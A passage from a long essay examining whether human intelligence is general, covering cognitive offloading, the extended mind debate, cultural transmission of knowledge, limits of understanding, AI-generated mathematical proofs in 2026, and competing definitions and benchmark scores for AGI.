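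As an illustration, the group built a network that chose moves in noughts and crosses and a second, nearly identical one that predicted the opponent's replies. Together, they could play out a game without a board. This shows that a system for recognising patterns can produce a sensible series of steps, though noughts and crosses is much simpler than mathematics. The group called its ideas highly speculative and admitted that inventing a new notation seems to take real insight into a problem, which may be a kind of abstract thought that the proposal leaves out.

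If they were right, a specialised brain can carry out general procedures. A visual system that evolved to recognise animals and faces can also recognise the next step of a sum, if somebody has invented a notation that makes the step visible. LeCun could therefore be right about the brain while Hassabis is right about some of what people can do with it.

### What offloading costs

Cognitive offloading is psychologists' term for using objects or movements to reduce mental work. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) cites David Kirsh and Paul Maglio's measurements of people playing Tetris, a video game in which players fit falling shapes together. Players took about a second to rotate a shape in their heads, but only about 0.3 seconds to rotate it on the screen, including the time to choose the button. They often rotated a shape on the screen just to find out whether it would fit.

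Reminders are a more familiar example. According to *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, they can reduce memory errors in experiments by a factor of ten or more. But *Get the unbalance right* reports that people tend to offload more than they need to, and that they offload more if an experimenter has previously allowed it.

The drawback of relying on an external aid often shows when the aid is gone. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021) asked people to copy patterns on a tablet. Participants could offload the task by looking back at the original instead of memorising it. In an experiment with 172 people, those who were inconvenienced each time they looked back did so less and copied less well, but remembered the patterns more accurately in a surprise test. In a second experiment of the same size, warning people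 about the test didn't remove the disadvantage of offloading. In a third, however, people who had to offload as much as possible and knew about the test almost made up the loss. This suggests that people can still learn while offloading, but that offloading makes it easy not to try.

AI assistants can take over much more than memory. *Outsourcing cognition* distinguishes aids that support thinking, such as reminders, from aids that replace some of it, such as predictive search. The same assistant can do either, depending on its instructions. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% lower on a later exam taken without chatbots. A version that gave hints written with teachers'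 help raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the drop in exam scores.

Experienced professionals may also lose skills. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study didn't assign doctors at random, so something else, such as a heavier workload, might explain part of the fall.

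Convenience probably has a large effect on how much thinking people offload. *Supporting Cognition With Modern Technology*, a review, found that people offload more when a device responds quickly and takes fewer steps to use. A person doing long multiplication on paper still has to do each single-digit multiplication, whereas a chatbot can return the answer in one step.

In Bastani's experiment, students did much better at mathematics while they had a chatbot, but once it was taken away they did worse than students who had never had one. Whether the chatbot increased or reduced mathematical ability therefore depends on whether the ability belongs to the student alone or to the student and chatbot together.

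### Is Otto's notebook part of Otto?

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that a person and the paper they write on can form a single thinking system. They compare a Tetris player who rotates shapes by pressing a button with one who rotates them just as fast using a brain implant. Most people would accept that the implant takes part in the player's thinking. If so, Clark and Chalmers say, it would be arbitrary to exclude the button merely because it is outside the skull. Another of their examples is long multiplication with pen and paper.

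Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument from thinking to beliefs. Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything important in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum, reads "53rd Street", and goes there too. They conclude that Otto already believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, just as Inga did before she remembered.

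The philosopher Brie Gertler, in *The Narrow Mind*, breaks the argument into steps, roughly as follows:

1. The notes in Otto's notebook explain what he does in the same way as beliefs stored in his brain would.
2. Beliefs stored in a brain are mental states.
3. Anything that has the same role as a mental state in explaining what someone does is also one of that person's mental states.
4. So the notes are mental states of Otto's.
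5. Anything that contains some of a person's mental states is part of that person's mind.
6. So the notebook is part of Otto's mind.

The first premise depends on how Otto uses his notebook. Clark and Chalmers point out that he nearly always consults it, can easily get at the information, and trusts it automatically. He also wrote the notes because he had accepted them as true, though Clark and Chalmers are less sure that this condition is necessary. A library book that someone opens once would not meet these conditions, and Clark and Chalmers thought the internet probably wouldn't either for most people.

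Gertler accepts that the argument is valid but rejects its second premise. Gertler holds that only what someone is thinking or feeling at the moment is strictly mental, and that stored memories count only because they can affect it. Otherwise, Gertler argues, two forgetful twins who shared a notebook would literally share beliefs, and neither would have any special access to their own mind. Gertler's view avoids this result but conflicts sharply with ordinary usage, because it places Inga's memory of the museum outside the mind along with Otto's notebook, as well as everyone's knowledge of the multiplication tables when they aren't using it.

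### Why did the pencil think?

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa begin *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke. Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4? "Because it was coupled to the mathematician." They argue that an object doesn't become part of something just by being connected to it. Nerves control muscles, for example, but aren't part of them. They accuse Clark and others of overlooking this, a mistake they call the coupling-constitution fallacy.

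Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa think a process counts as cognitive because of what happens inside it. It must, among other things, involve representations that don't get their meaning from convention. The marks "53rd Street" mean a particular street only because English speakers use them that way, but a person's thought about the street doesn't depend on such an agreement. Adams and Aizawa also argue that brains store and process information by different principles from notebooks and electronic devices, so a science of memory covering all of them would have few interesting laws.

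Clark thinks the joke rests on the wrong question. He finds it almost unintelligible to ask whether a pencil, or even a neuron, is "cognitive" by itself (quoted in the blog post *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2*, 2010). A neuron doesn't think that 2 + 2 = 4 either, but it can be part of a brain that does. Clark's reply to Adams and Aizawa, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, attributes much of the dispute to miscommunication.

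Clark also argues that thinking can involve conventional symbols, as when someone imagines overlapping circles to solve a logic problem. Adams and Aizawa reply that drawn circles get their meaning from convention, but the mental image may get its meaning in another way. The example doesn't settle much, because the two sides disagree about what gives the imagined circles their meaning.

The charge of fallacy doesn't seem to apply to the Otto argument, which relies on what the notes do for Otto, not just on his carrying them. In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher agree that the main argument avoids the fallacy, but they add that thinking spreads across a person and a tool only if the whole system takes responsibility for what its symbols mean. This condition is useful for long multiplication, where pencil and paper help to find errors but only the person cares whether the answer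 is right. Someone who writes 28,942 by mistake, for example, may notice that 300 × 900 is already 270,000 and go back to look for the error.

Deciding whether human intelligence is general does not require deciding where the mind ends. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* explains that supporters of "embedded" cognition agree that people think with the help of their surroundings, but deny that the surroundings are part of the mind. Both sides would make the same predictions about how quickly somebody multiplies 317 by 913 with a pencil. They disagree about how to describe the result, so a report of human abilities can state which tools the person had.

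### An assistant that can answer back

Clark has applied the theory to AI. In an interview that Stephen Downes quoted in 2025, Clark says that outside information, if properly integrated with what the brain knows, "counts as part of your extended mind". He expects people to get used to this as they use more personalised AI. But he also told New Scientist that "offloading begets offloading", and he worries that people who come to depend on generative AI will be vulnerable if the services stop working.

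A chatbot meets Clark and Chalmers's conditions for Otto's notebook less well than a diary does. It may always be available, but it often produces statements that its user has never seen and so can't have accepted earlier. The condition of automatic trust is a bigger problem, because chatbots make mistakes. A user who checks the answers is treating the chatbot more like a colleague than like Otto's notebook. A user who doesn't check them comes closer to meeting the conditions, but is more likely to accept false answers.

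*Generative midtended cognition* (2024) proposes a separate category for AI that contributes while somebody is still writing or drawing. When a program suggests the second half of a sentence, for example, it may change what the writer was going to say. The extended mind theory doesn't fit this case very well, because its example, Otto's notebook, gives back only what Otto put into it.

Clark and Chalmers point out that removing the external part of a thinking system lowers its performance, as removing part of the brain would. This is true of both paper and chatbots, but removing the person instead helps show how they differ. Paper does nothing without a person, while a person without paper can still multiply slowly, scratch the sum in sand or look for another sheet. So when somebody uses paper for arithmetic, then chess, then a shopping list, nearly all the versatility comes from the person.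 A chatbot without its user can still multiply, translate and write programs if somebody else asks. The range of tasks a person and a chatbot can do together may therefore be better evidence of the chatbot's versatility than of the person's.

### Brain, person with tools, or group

Whether humans are general depends on the unit one assesses. The table compares four units on the three abilities, and its entries are judgements based on the evidence so far.

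| Unit | Running any procedure | Learning any task | Performing any task well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain alone | Short procedures only, in practice | A wide range, within the limits of memory | No |
| Person with pencil and paper | Yes, with unlimited paper and time and careful checking | A wider range, because notes and diagrams help | No, mainly for lack of speed |
| Person with a computer | Yes, and often quickly | Similar, though the computer may do a task that the person never learns | Many more tasks, but not all |
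| Group with tools | Yes, and the work can outlast any member | More tasks than one person has time to learn | Still more tasks, but not all |

The two camps disagree partly because they assess different things. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that the brain alone is generally intelligent, while Hassabis includes people's tools. If LeCun's chess player could use the $30 gadget, the player would play at least as well as the gadget, but nobody would take this as proof that the player is good at chess.

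A fair comparison between a person and a computer has to give both similar help, or state the difference. A computer stores intermediate results in its own memory, so it seems unfair to forbid a person pencil and paper. But if the person may use any tool, that includes the computer, and the comparison becomes pointless. For many purposes, paper is a reasonable limit, because it stores what people write but doesn't carry out any of the steps. The limit isn't perfectly sharp, since a printed table of square roots contains the results of someone else's calculations.

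A group often has an ability that none of its members has individually. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* distinguishes the extended mind theory, which is about what belongs to an individual's mind, from the study of distributed cognition, which is about how people and objects share the work. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who developed the distributed cognition approach, studied sailors navigating a US Navy ship near land. Some measured the directions of landmarks, another recorded the measurements, and another drew lines on a chart to find the ship's position. The team navigated the ship, though most of its members did only a small part of the work.

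Clark and Chalmers allow that one person's beliefs might be partly in somebody else's head. They mention the basketball coach John Wooden, who was bad at names and relied on his wife, Nell, to remember them. A good memory for names is better attributed to the couple than to Wooden himself.

A person multiplying with pencil and paper also relies on other people. Mathematicians in India developed the digits and place-value system that make 317 × 913 easy, scholars writing in Arabic helped spread them, and a teacher usually has to explain them. Someone who grew up alone on an island with plenty of paper would have the external memory but would be very unlikely to invent long multiplication.

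## Whether shared, formalised knowledge lets people understand anything

In the 1948 report on paper machines, Turing wrote that a person who grows up in isolation develops no intellectual power. People spend roughly their first twenty years absorbing other people's techniques, and may then make a few discoveries of their own and pass them on. Turing therefore saw the search for new techniques as the work of the whole human community, and called it the cultural search.

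If he was right, we can't judge what people can come to understand by what one person could invent. Perhaps people can understand anything if somebody eventually finds it and writes it down in a form others can use.

### Using what you could not have invented

In the third century BC, Archimedes found the area between a parabola and a straight line by filling it with an endless series of smaller and smaller triangles. Few people could have thought of that method, but a student with a few weeks of calculus can find the area under the curve y = x² between 0 and 1 by raising the power by one and dividing by the new power. This gives x³/3, so the area is 1/3. The student can use the same rule for y = x⁷, where the area is 1/8, without needing a new idea.

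Calculus is formalised knowledge, meaning knowledge in explicit symbols and rules that others can learn, apply and check. With calculus, people can choose a rule to apply instead of searching for a clever argument. An algorithm specifies which rule to apply at each step, so they don't have to choose.

A proof system does something similar for checking by listing the axioms and the permitted steps, so anyone patient enough can confirm that each line of a proof follows from earlier ones. Checking a proof is often far easier than finding it. For example, finding the factors of 8,633 by trying one prime after another takes 24 divisions, but confirming that they are 89 and 97 takes one multiplication.

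### White bears and rice farmers

Rules like these are useful only to people who will reason from them, and some psychologists have thought that the habit of doing so comes from culture. In 1931 and 1932, the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria interviewed villagers in Central Asia, many of whom had never been to school. He told them that all bears in the far north, where there is snow, are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. He then asked what colour the bears there are. Unschooled villagers often replied that they had never been there, or that he should ask somebody who had. People with even a little schooling usually said "white". Luria concluded that reasoning from words alone develops with schooling and new kinds of work.

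The villagers may simply have refused to reason from the premises they were given. The psychologist Sylvia Scribner later described similar interviews with Kpelle farmers in Liberia. One farmer was told that all Kpelle men are rice farmers and that Mr Smith is not a rice farmer, then asked whether Mr Smith is a Kpelle man. He said that he couldn't answer because he didn't know Mr Smith. His answer is a valid deduction from the premise that one should only talk about people one knows. Maria Dias, Antonio Roazzi and Paul Harris (2005) found that Brazilian adults with little or no schooling reasoned much better from unfamiliar premises when the experimenter set the story on another planet. School may mainly teach people to accept a stranger's premises for the sake of argument.

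Luria also couldn't separate the effects of school from those of reading, because the villagers he studied usually had both or neither. Scribner and Michael Cole were able to separate them among the Vai of Liberia, who have their own script, which they learn from friends and relatives and use mostly for letters and accounts. Other Vai learned to read Arabic for religious study or English at school. In *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981), Scribner and Cole reported that reading Vai did little for abstract reasoning. Schooling made more difference, especially to how well people explained their answers. Each kind of literacy helped with tasks that resembled its everyday use. Students of the Qur'an, for example, were good at learning a list by adding one item at a time. Literacy alone doesn't seem to improve thinking in general.

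People don't need school to think in rules, either. *Symbols and mental programs*, by Dehaene, Al Roumi and colleagues, describes experiments in which people watched a sequence of eight positions around an octagon. Eight is too many to remember one by one, and people got more than half of the irregular sequences wrong. They did much better when the positions formed a zigzag or two squares, and could often anticipate the rest after three to five positions. Preschool children could do this, and so could Mundurucu speakers in the Amazon with little or no formal education. Dehaene and colleagues think people store a short mental program, such as "turn a quarter of the way round, four times", and put such programs inside one another. If so, school would give people better programs for a capacity they already have.

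### How many people a skill needs

A community can also lose techniques. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004) described this with a model in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few people get lucky or have a good idea and surpass it. The average change in skill from one generation to the next is:

Δz = −α + β(ln N + 0.577)

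- N is the number of learners.
- α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, so it is large for skills that are hard to learn.
- β is how much the copies vary.
- ln N is the natural logarithm of N. More learners means a better chance of an exceptionally good copy.

Skill grows only if the number of learners, N, is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). The group needs about 620 learners if α is seven times β, and about 4,500 if α is nine times β. A moderate increase in difficulty can therefore put a skill out of reach of a small group, even if its members are as clever as anyone else.

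Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. About 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived, and they had no bone tools, although archaeologists have found older ones on the island. Henrich suggested that the population had been too small to maintain its more difficult skills.

Critics doubt both the Tasmanian example and the model. Dwight Read argued that hunter-gatherers' tools depend on the climate and the risk of going hungry, not on population size, so the Tasmanians may have had the tools they needed. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) questioned whether people pick out the best expert and copy only that person. The field evidence is mixed. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) found more kinds of fishing tools on Pacific islands with more people, while Mark Collard and colleagues found that risk predicted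 hunter-gatherers' tools better than population size did. In a computer game run by Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013), larger groups were better at preserving the instructions for a complicated fishing net. Group size can evidently matter, but it's hard to say how much it mattered in Tasmania.

The model also suggests why formalising a skill is useful. If good written instructions halved α from nine times β to four and a half times β, about 50 learners would be enough instead of 4,500.

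### Orangutans with language

In *How Smart Are Humans?*, a piece presented as free speculation, Joar Skalse proposes that culture may explain most of what people have achieved, and that individual brains may be less remarkable than they look. If people were born able to use complex language but were otherwise only about 1.5 times as intelligent as other primates, they could still accumulate knowledge over generations and would eventually go to space. Skalse wouldn't be surprised if orangutans with language eventually outcompeted humans without it. So we can't judge how far apart the individual minds of people and orangutans are from the fact that only people have built rockets.

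Skalse also mentions children who grew up among animals and seemed no better than animals at solving problems. This is weak evidence, as commenters on the essay point out. Few such stories are well documented, and some of the children may have had disabilities from birth. Genie, an American girl whose family kept her isolated until she was 13, never fully acquired a first language, but she had also suffered severe abuse.

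Another commenter asked whether a monkey that could communicate perfectly, but was no cleverer in any other way, could learn calculus. If it couldn't, learning from culture takes other abilities besides communication. In the 1970s, researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him about 125 signs, but he never learned to combine them into real sentences. Skalse could reply that Nim lacked the language ability that, under the hypothesis, only people have. But the ability to keep building ideas out of other ideas looks like a large part of intelligence rather than an addition to it. Skalse is right that rockets are poor evidence about individual brains, but the figure of 1.5 is a guess.

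### Deutsch's argument

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, goes much further than Turing. He argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and in interviews that people can understand anything that can be understood. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Brains are universal hardware, so with enough time and memory they can run any program.
2. A program can simulate any physical process, including whatever happens in another being when it understands something.
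3. Universal computers differ only in speed and memory.
4. People can use technology to increase their own speed and memory.
5. People can create explanations, and nothing limits which ones they can create.
6. So people can understand anything that any other being can.

A person with paper can run any program, so the hardware premise is acceptable if paper counts. The simulation premise would fail if Penrose were right about the brain, but there is no good evidence that he is. niplav objects that almost all computable strings of symbols are out of reach in a finite universe. This is true, but those strings are out of reach for everyone, and Deutsch compares people only with other beings in the same universe. Deutsch accepts that no computer inside the universe could simulate all of it.

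The premise about technology is less secure. In an interview that niplav quotes, Deutsch says that if a computer can think faster than a brain, people can use it to think just as fast. But someone who reads forecasts from a machine that predicts earthquakes understands no more about earthquakes than before. To understand more, they would need the machine to become part of their thinking, as Clark and Chalmers believe a notebook can. And if we allow unlimited additions, a mouse could understand calculus too. Deutsch would say that more memory would not be enough, because the mouse lacks the right program, which people already have.

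The answer then depends on whether people can create any explanation. Deutsch's evidence is the success of science. People have explained stars and atoms, though their brains didn't evolve to do so. He also argues that if part of the world were inexplicable, nothing would be fully explicable, because the inexplicable part could affect the rest at any time. But a gap in our understanding of one part of the world doesn't ruin every explanation of the rest. People understood a great deal about the weather before they knew that atoms had nuclei.

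Contrary sequences also show that no fixed method of learning can find every rule, though a being that knew a rule the method missed could tell the learner. So the most defensible version of Deutsch's claim is that people could understand any explanation if somebody explained it to them well enough, which makes shared knowledge essential.

### All or nothing

Deutsch's argument makes the ability to explain things all-or-nothing. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an essay on AI safety, Thane Ruthenis similarly claims that a system either has general intelligence or doesn't, and that people have it.

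Ruthenis starts from Turing-completeness, which a system either has or lacks. People can also model any mathematical object, and they can treat a complicated system as one simpler thing, such as a series of chess moves as a strategy or a mass of traders as a market. The simpler thing follows its own rules, which people can also learn. Some systems may be too big to fit in a brain, but Ruthenis calls this a difference of quantity and notes that people can use pen and paper.

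He thinks a general agent must have this ability because the world is larger than any mind in it. An agent therefore has to simplify, and it can't know in advance what the simplified rules will be like. But an ant also lives in a world much larger than its mind, and it gets by without being able to model a market. One could reply that ants aren't general agents, but then the claim would be true only by definition.

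In the comments on *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis says that a universally capable system must be able to model any new environment and turn any such model into plans. A memory with a simple control program might provide the models without being able to use them. He thinks the ability to plan has a sharp boundary because Turing-completeness does. That doesn't follow, because how well a system uses its models can improve gradually. Even Turing-completeness has a sharp boundary only for machines with unlimited memory, which brains don't have. Chollet's view that generality comes in degrees fits real brains more easily.

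*Do any humans have the general-intelligence property?* answers that nearly all of them do, but that the brain's limited computing power and their inability to rewrite their own instincts hold them back. Ruthenis also allows that a mind might have the property but seldom use it. These qualifications make the claim more believable and much harder to test.

Ruthenis thought that language models, for example, had an enormous number of ready-made abstractions but couldn't develop new ones. A model that has never seen the name "vulpnftj" can still add 3 to it after being told that it equals −1, because it already has an abstraction for variables. But language models have since solved major open problems in many fields of mathematics. Either they can develop new abstractions after all, or ready-made ones are enough to solve much more than Ruthenis expected.

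### Thoughts nobody can think

Noam Chomsky holds nearly the opposite view to Deutsch's. He divides questions into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they aren't. A rat can learn many mazes, but it will never learn one in which it must turn right at every prime-numbered junction, because it has no concept of a prime. People are animals too, and in Chomsky's view the inborn structure that lets every child learn a language so quickly must also put some ideas out of reach, just as the genes that give an embryo arms prevent it from growing wings.

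The philosopher Colin McGinn (1989) made this more exact. A mind is "cognitively closed" to a theory if none of its ways of forming concepts could ever lead it to grasp that theory. He thinks human minds are closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness:

1. Some property of the brain explains consciousness.
2. Introspection can't reveal this property, because it shows us our experiences but not our brains.
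3. Observation can't reveal it either, because it shows us only things in space, such as cells and signals.
4. Scientists infer new concepts to explain what they observe, and nothing they observe in a brain requires consciousness to explain it.
5. So people have no route to the concept they would need.

The mathematician Richard Hamming (1980) argued that, since dogs can smell and hear things that people can't, it shouldn't be surprising if there are thoughts that people can't think.

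The comparison with dogs is weaker than it looks, because people discovered the sounds that dogs can hear and they can't, and can measure them with a microphone. Daniel Dennett objected that the comparison with rats also fails, because rats aren't puzzled by prime numbers, whereas people can at least ask the questions that are supposed to be beyond them. McGinn can fairly reply that asking a question may take fewer concepts than understanding its answer.

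His fourth step seems the most doubtful. Scientists also have people's reports of their experiences, and they can try to explain these reports along with the cells and signals. Nobody can tell a mystery from a merely unsolved problem. In 1835, the philosopher Auguste Comte said that people would never find out what stars are made of. Within about 25 years, scientists were identifying chemical elements from the colours in starlight.

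This suggests that what people can picture is a bad guide to what they can understand, though it doesn't prove that they can understand everything. Physicists use quantum mechanics to predict experimental results extremely accurately, although Richard Feynman, one of its leading experts, said that nobody understood it. Formal knowledge lets people calculate with ideas they can't picture, but that may not be the same as understanding them.

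### Running a theory

The philosopher John Searle (1980) imagined himself in a room, following an English rulebook for answering notes in Chinese. The rules are so good that people outside think they are writing to a native speaker. But Searle doesn't understand a word of Chinese, and he argued that a computer running the same rules wouldn't either.

The best-known reply to Searle is that he is only one part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese. This may be a good defence of the claim that computers can understand, but it doesn't help Deutsch, because even if the room understands Chinese, the person in it doesn't. Similarly, a clerk could work through an alien theory of gravity without knowing that it was about gravity. Being able to run any program therefore doesn't show that a person can understand everything.

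People who understand a method, rather than just follow it, can usually adapt it to a slightly different problem, notice when an answer must be wrong, and say which steps matter and which are routine. Anybody can run a computer program, for example, but changing one safely requires some idea of what its parts are for. *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) applies this comparison to mathematics. Letovsky's doctoral thesis examined what it means to understand a program, partly by studying what programmers said aloud while they maintained software. He hopes some of the lessons carry over to proofs, because the two have a deep correspondence.

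People can also understand the same fact more or less well. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He wrote down cubes and took the differences between neighbours, then the differences between the differences:

| Row | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| Differences | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
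| Differences again | 12, 18, 24 |
| And again | 6, 6 |

The last row is always 6, which is 3 × 2 × 1. For fourth powers, the process ends in 24, which is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and so on. This didn't prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but when a teacher later covered the subject, Gowers understood it much better than he otherwise would have.

### A proof that passed before anyone had read it

Until recently, this distinction mattered little in research mathematics, because whoever proved a theorem normally understood the proof. In 2026 that stopped being true.

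A 2 × 2 table of numbers, with a and b in the top row and c and d below, has determinant ad − bc and permanent ad + bc. In larger tables, each product contains one number from every row and column. The determinant adds half of these products and subtracts the rest, while the permanent adds them all. A 13 × 13 table has over six billion products. A well-known shortcut finds the determinant by subtracting multiples of one row from another, which takes about n³ steps for an n × n table. In 1979, Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut, or in technical terms, that VP ≠ VNP. VP contains the families of formulas that can be computed with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. VNP contains the permanent and appears to be a larger class.

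Anthropic released an AI-written proof on 23 November 2026, and OpenAI released another later that day. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) steps, for some positive constant c. With logarithms to base 2, any polynomial n^k equals 2^(k log n). If c is 1, for simplicity, the lower bound exceeds n^k once log n is greater than k³. For n³, that happens when n passes about 134 million. The bound eventually exceeds n^k for every k, so no polynomial number of steps is enough.

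The proof came with a version in Lean, a programming language for checking proofs. A small program called the kernel confirms that every step follows from the axioms. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic's notes: "No human mathematician has checked the proof."

A day later, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Lean had certified the proofs to a standard well above a journal's. He began his explanation of how they worked with "From what little I understand so far", but he could already tell that both compress something and then finish with a diagonalization, the trick behind the contrary sequence. So one of the world's leading experts on the subject understood a good deal, including that the theorem was true, what it implied and roughly how the method worked, but he did not yet understand the proof.

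The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, three days earlier, is a more extreme case. It has about 17.4 million lines of Lean, which would take some 20 months just to read at a line a second, eight hours a day. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the Lean organisation that ran the check had "full confidence" in it. But Terence Tao told reporters that mathematicians had "learned almost nothing" from it, and compared the work to strip-mining, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*.

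Even with a perfect proof checker, people have to understand a formal statement well enough to make sure it means what it should. For the Riemann hypothesis, this check began by comparing the formal statement with a definition that experts had already reviewed.

### What the medallists want

In September, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A solution used to be a reliable sign that somebody had a new insight. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify it until it was fit for a textbook. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods* quotes one signatory, Hugo Duminil-Copin, as saying that being airdropped on the summit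 of Everest is very different from climbing it.

Gowers agreed with much of this but didn't sign, because some mathematicians care most about solving problems and value understanding as a means to that. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't digested. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for instance, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, says he believes results that Lean has verified, but he calls this an appeal to authority and doesn't count himself as *knowing* them until he has studied the proofs.

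Nguyen is right that partial understanding is normal, but somebody had understood each part of the classification, and readers could ask them about it. When no one has understood a proof, the people it is passed on to learn very little beyond the fact that its conclusion is true.

This needn't last. In October, OpenAI released a 49-page proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Within weeks, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had condensed the argument to half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster way to find the cheapest network connecting a set of points. The main ideas came entirely from an AI model, and the three then checked, simplified and clarified the result. Turing's cultural search can apparently continue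 when a machine makes the discovery, as long as people still simplify and clarify the result or get a machine to explain it.

Some proofs, however, will never fit on half a page. Suppose there were a formula that took the length of any statement and gave a limit on the length of its shortest proof. One could then decide whether a statement was provable by checking every possible proof up to that limit. Turing showed in 1936 that no method can decide this, so no such formula exists. Some fairly short statements therefore have proofs, but none that a person could read in a lifetime. New axioms can shorten some of these proofs, but any consistent system with a fixed, mechanically checkable list of axioms will have the same problem. No being with a limited amount of time, human or otherwise, can follow such proofs line by line.

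## What this implies for the target of AGI design

People can learn far more than evolution prepared them for, but they can't learn everything, and much of what they achieve depends on paper and other people. The designers of a "general" machine therefore have to decide whether it should match what one person can do, match what people can learn, or exceed both.

### Four targets

One possible target is an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, which is how *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI. A second is universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter's score across all computable environments. A third comes from Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning. ARC Prize, which runs tests based on this idea, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human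 can, as efficiently as a human can. The fourth is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which Goldfeder and colleagues proposed in February 2026. An AI has SAI if it can learn to exceed people at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do.

| Target | Ability it measures | Tasks that count | View of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educated adult | Performing | Ten kinds of human mental ability | The only known example of general intelligence |
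| Universal intelligence | Performing, with learning included | Every environment a computer could simulate | One agent among many, perhaps with a modest score |
| Efficient skill acquisition | Learning | Any skill a human can acquire | General within the human range |
| SAI | Learning | Everything people can do, plus useful tasks they can't | Specialists who adapt quickly |

### An adult, scored out of 100

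Hendrycks and colleagues take their ten abilities from the theory behind most IQ tests and give each one 10% of the total score. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing but nothing for storing long-term memories. One memory test is to teach the AI an invented cipher, give it 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and then ask it to encrypt a message.

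The standard is higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every area they test. On one kind of puzzle, an AI gets full marks only if it matches or beats the 90th percentile of people. At most about one person in ten could therefore score 100%, so most people would not count as generally intelligent by this test.

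Adding up the scores also hides serious weaknesses. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* argues that a severe weakness in one ability should pull down the whole score, because people with such a weakness usually have trouble functioning. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores instead of adding them, would give GPT-5 zero. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend publishing all ten scores. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the psychological theory is independent of AI, but whoever chose the weights and adapted the tests for this purpose should disclose those choices.

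### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's latest test, puts a player in a series of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the controls, the goal and how to reach it. About 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, tried the games first. People can solve all of the games, though not everyone who tries a level completes it. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. An earlier version of the baseline used the second-best player instead, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this made some scores depend too much on luck, since one unlucky early choice could rule out a good result.

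ARC Prize lists these scores for 2026:

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | OpenAI GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| 2 September | OpenAI GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 9 November | Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Google Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
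| 17 November | OpenAI GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

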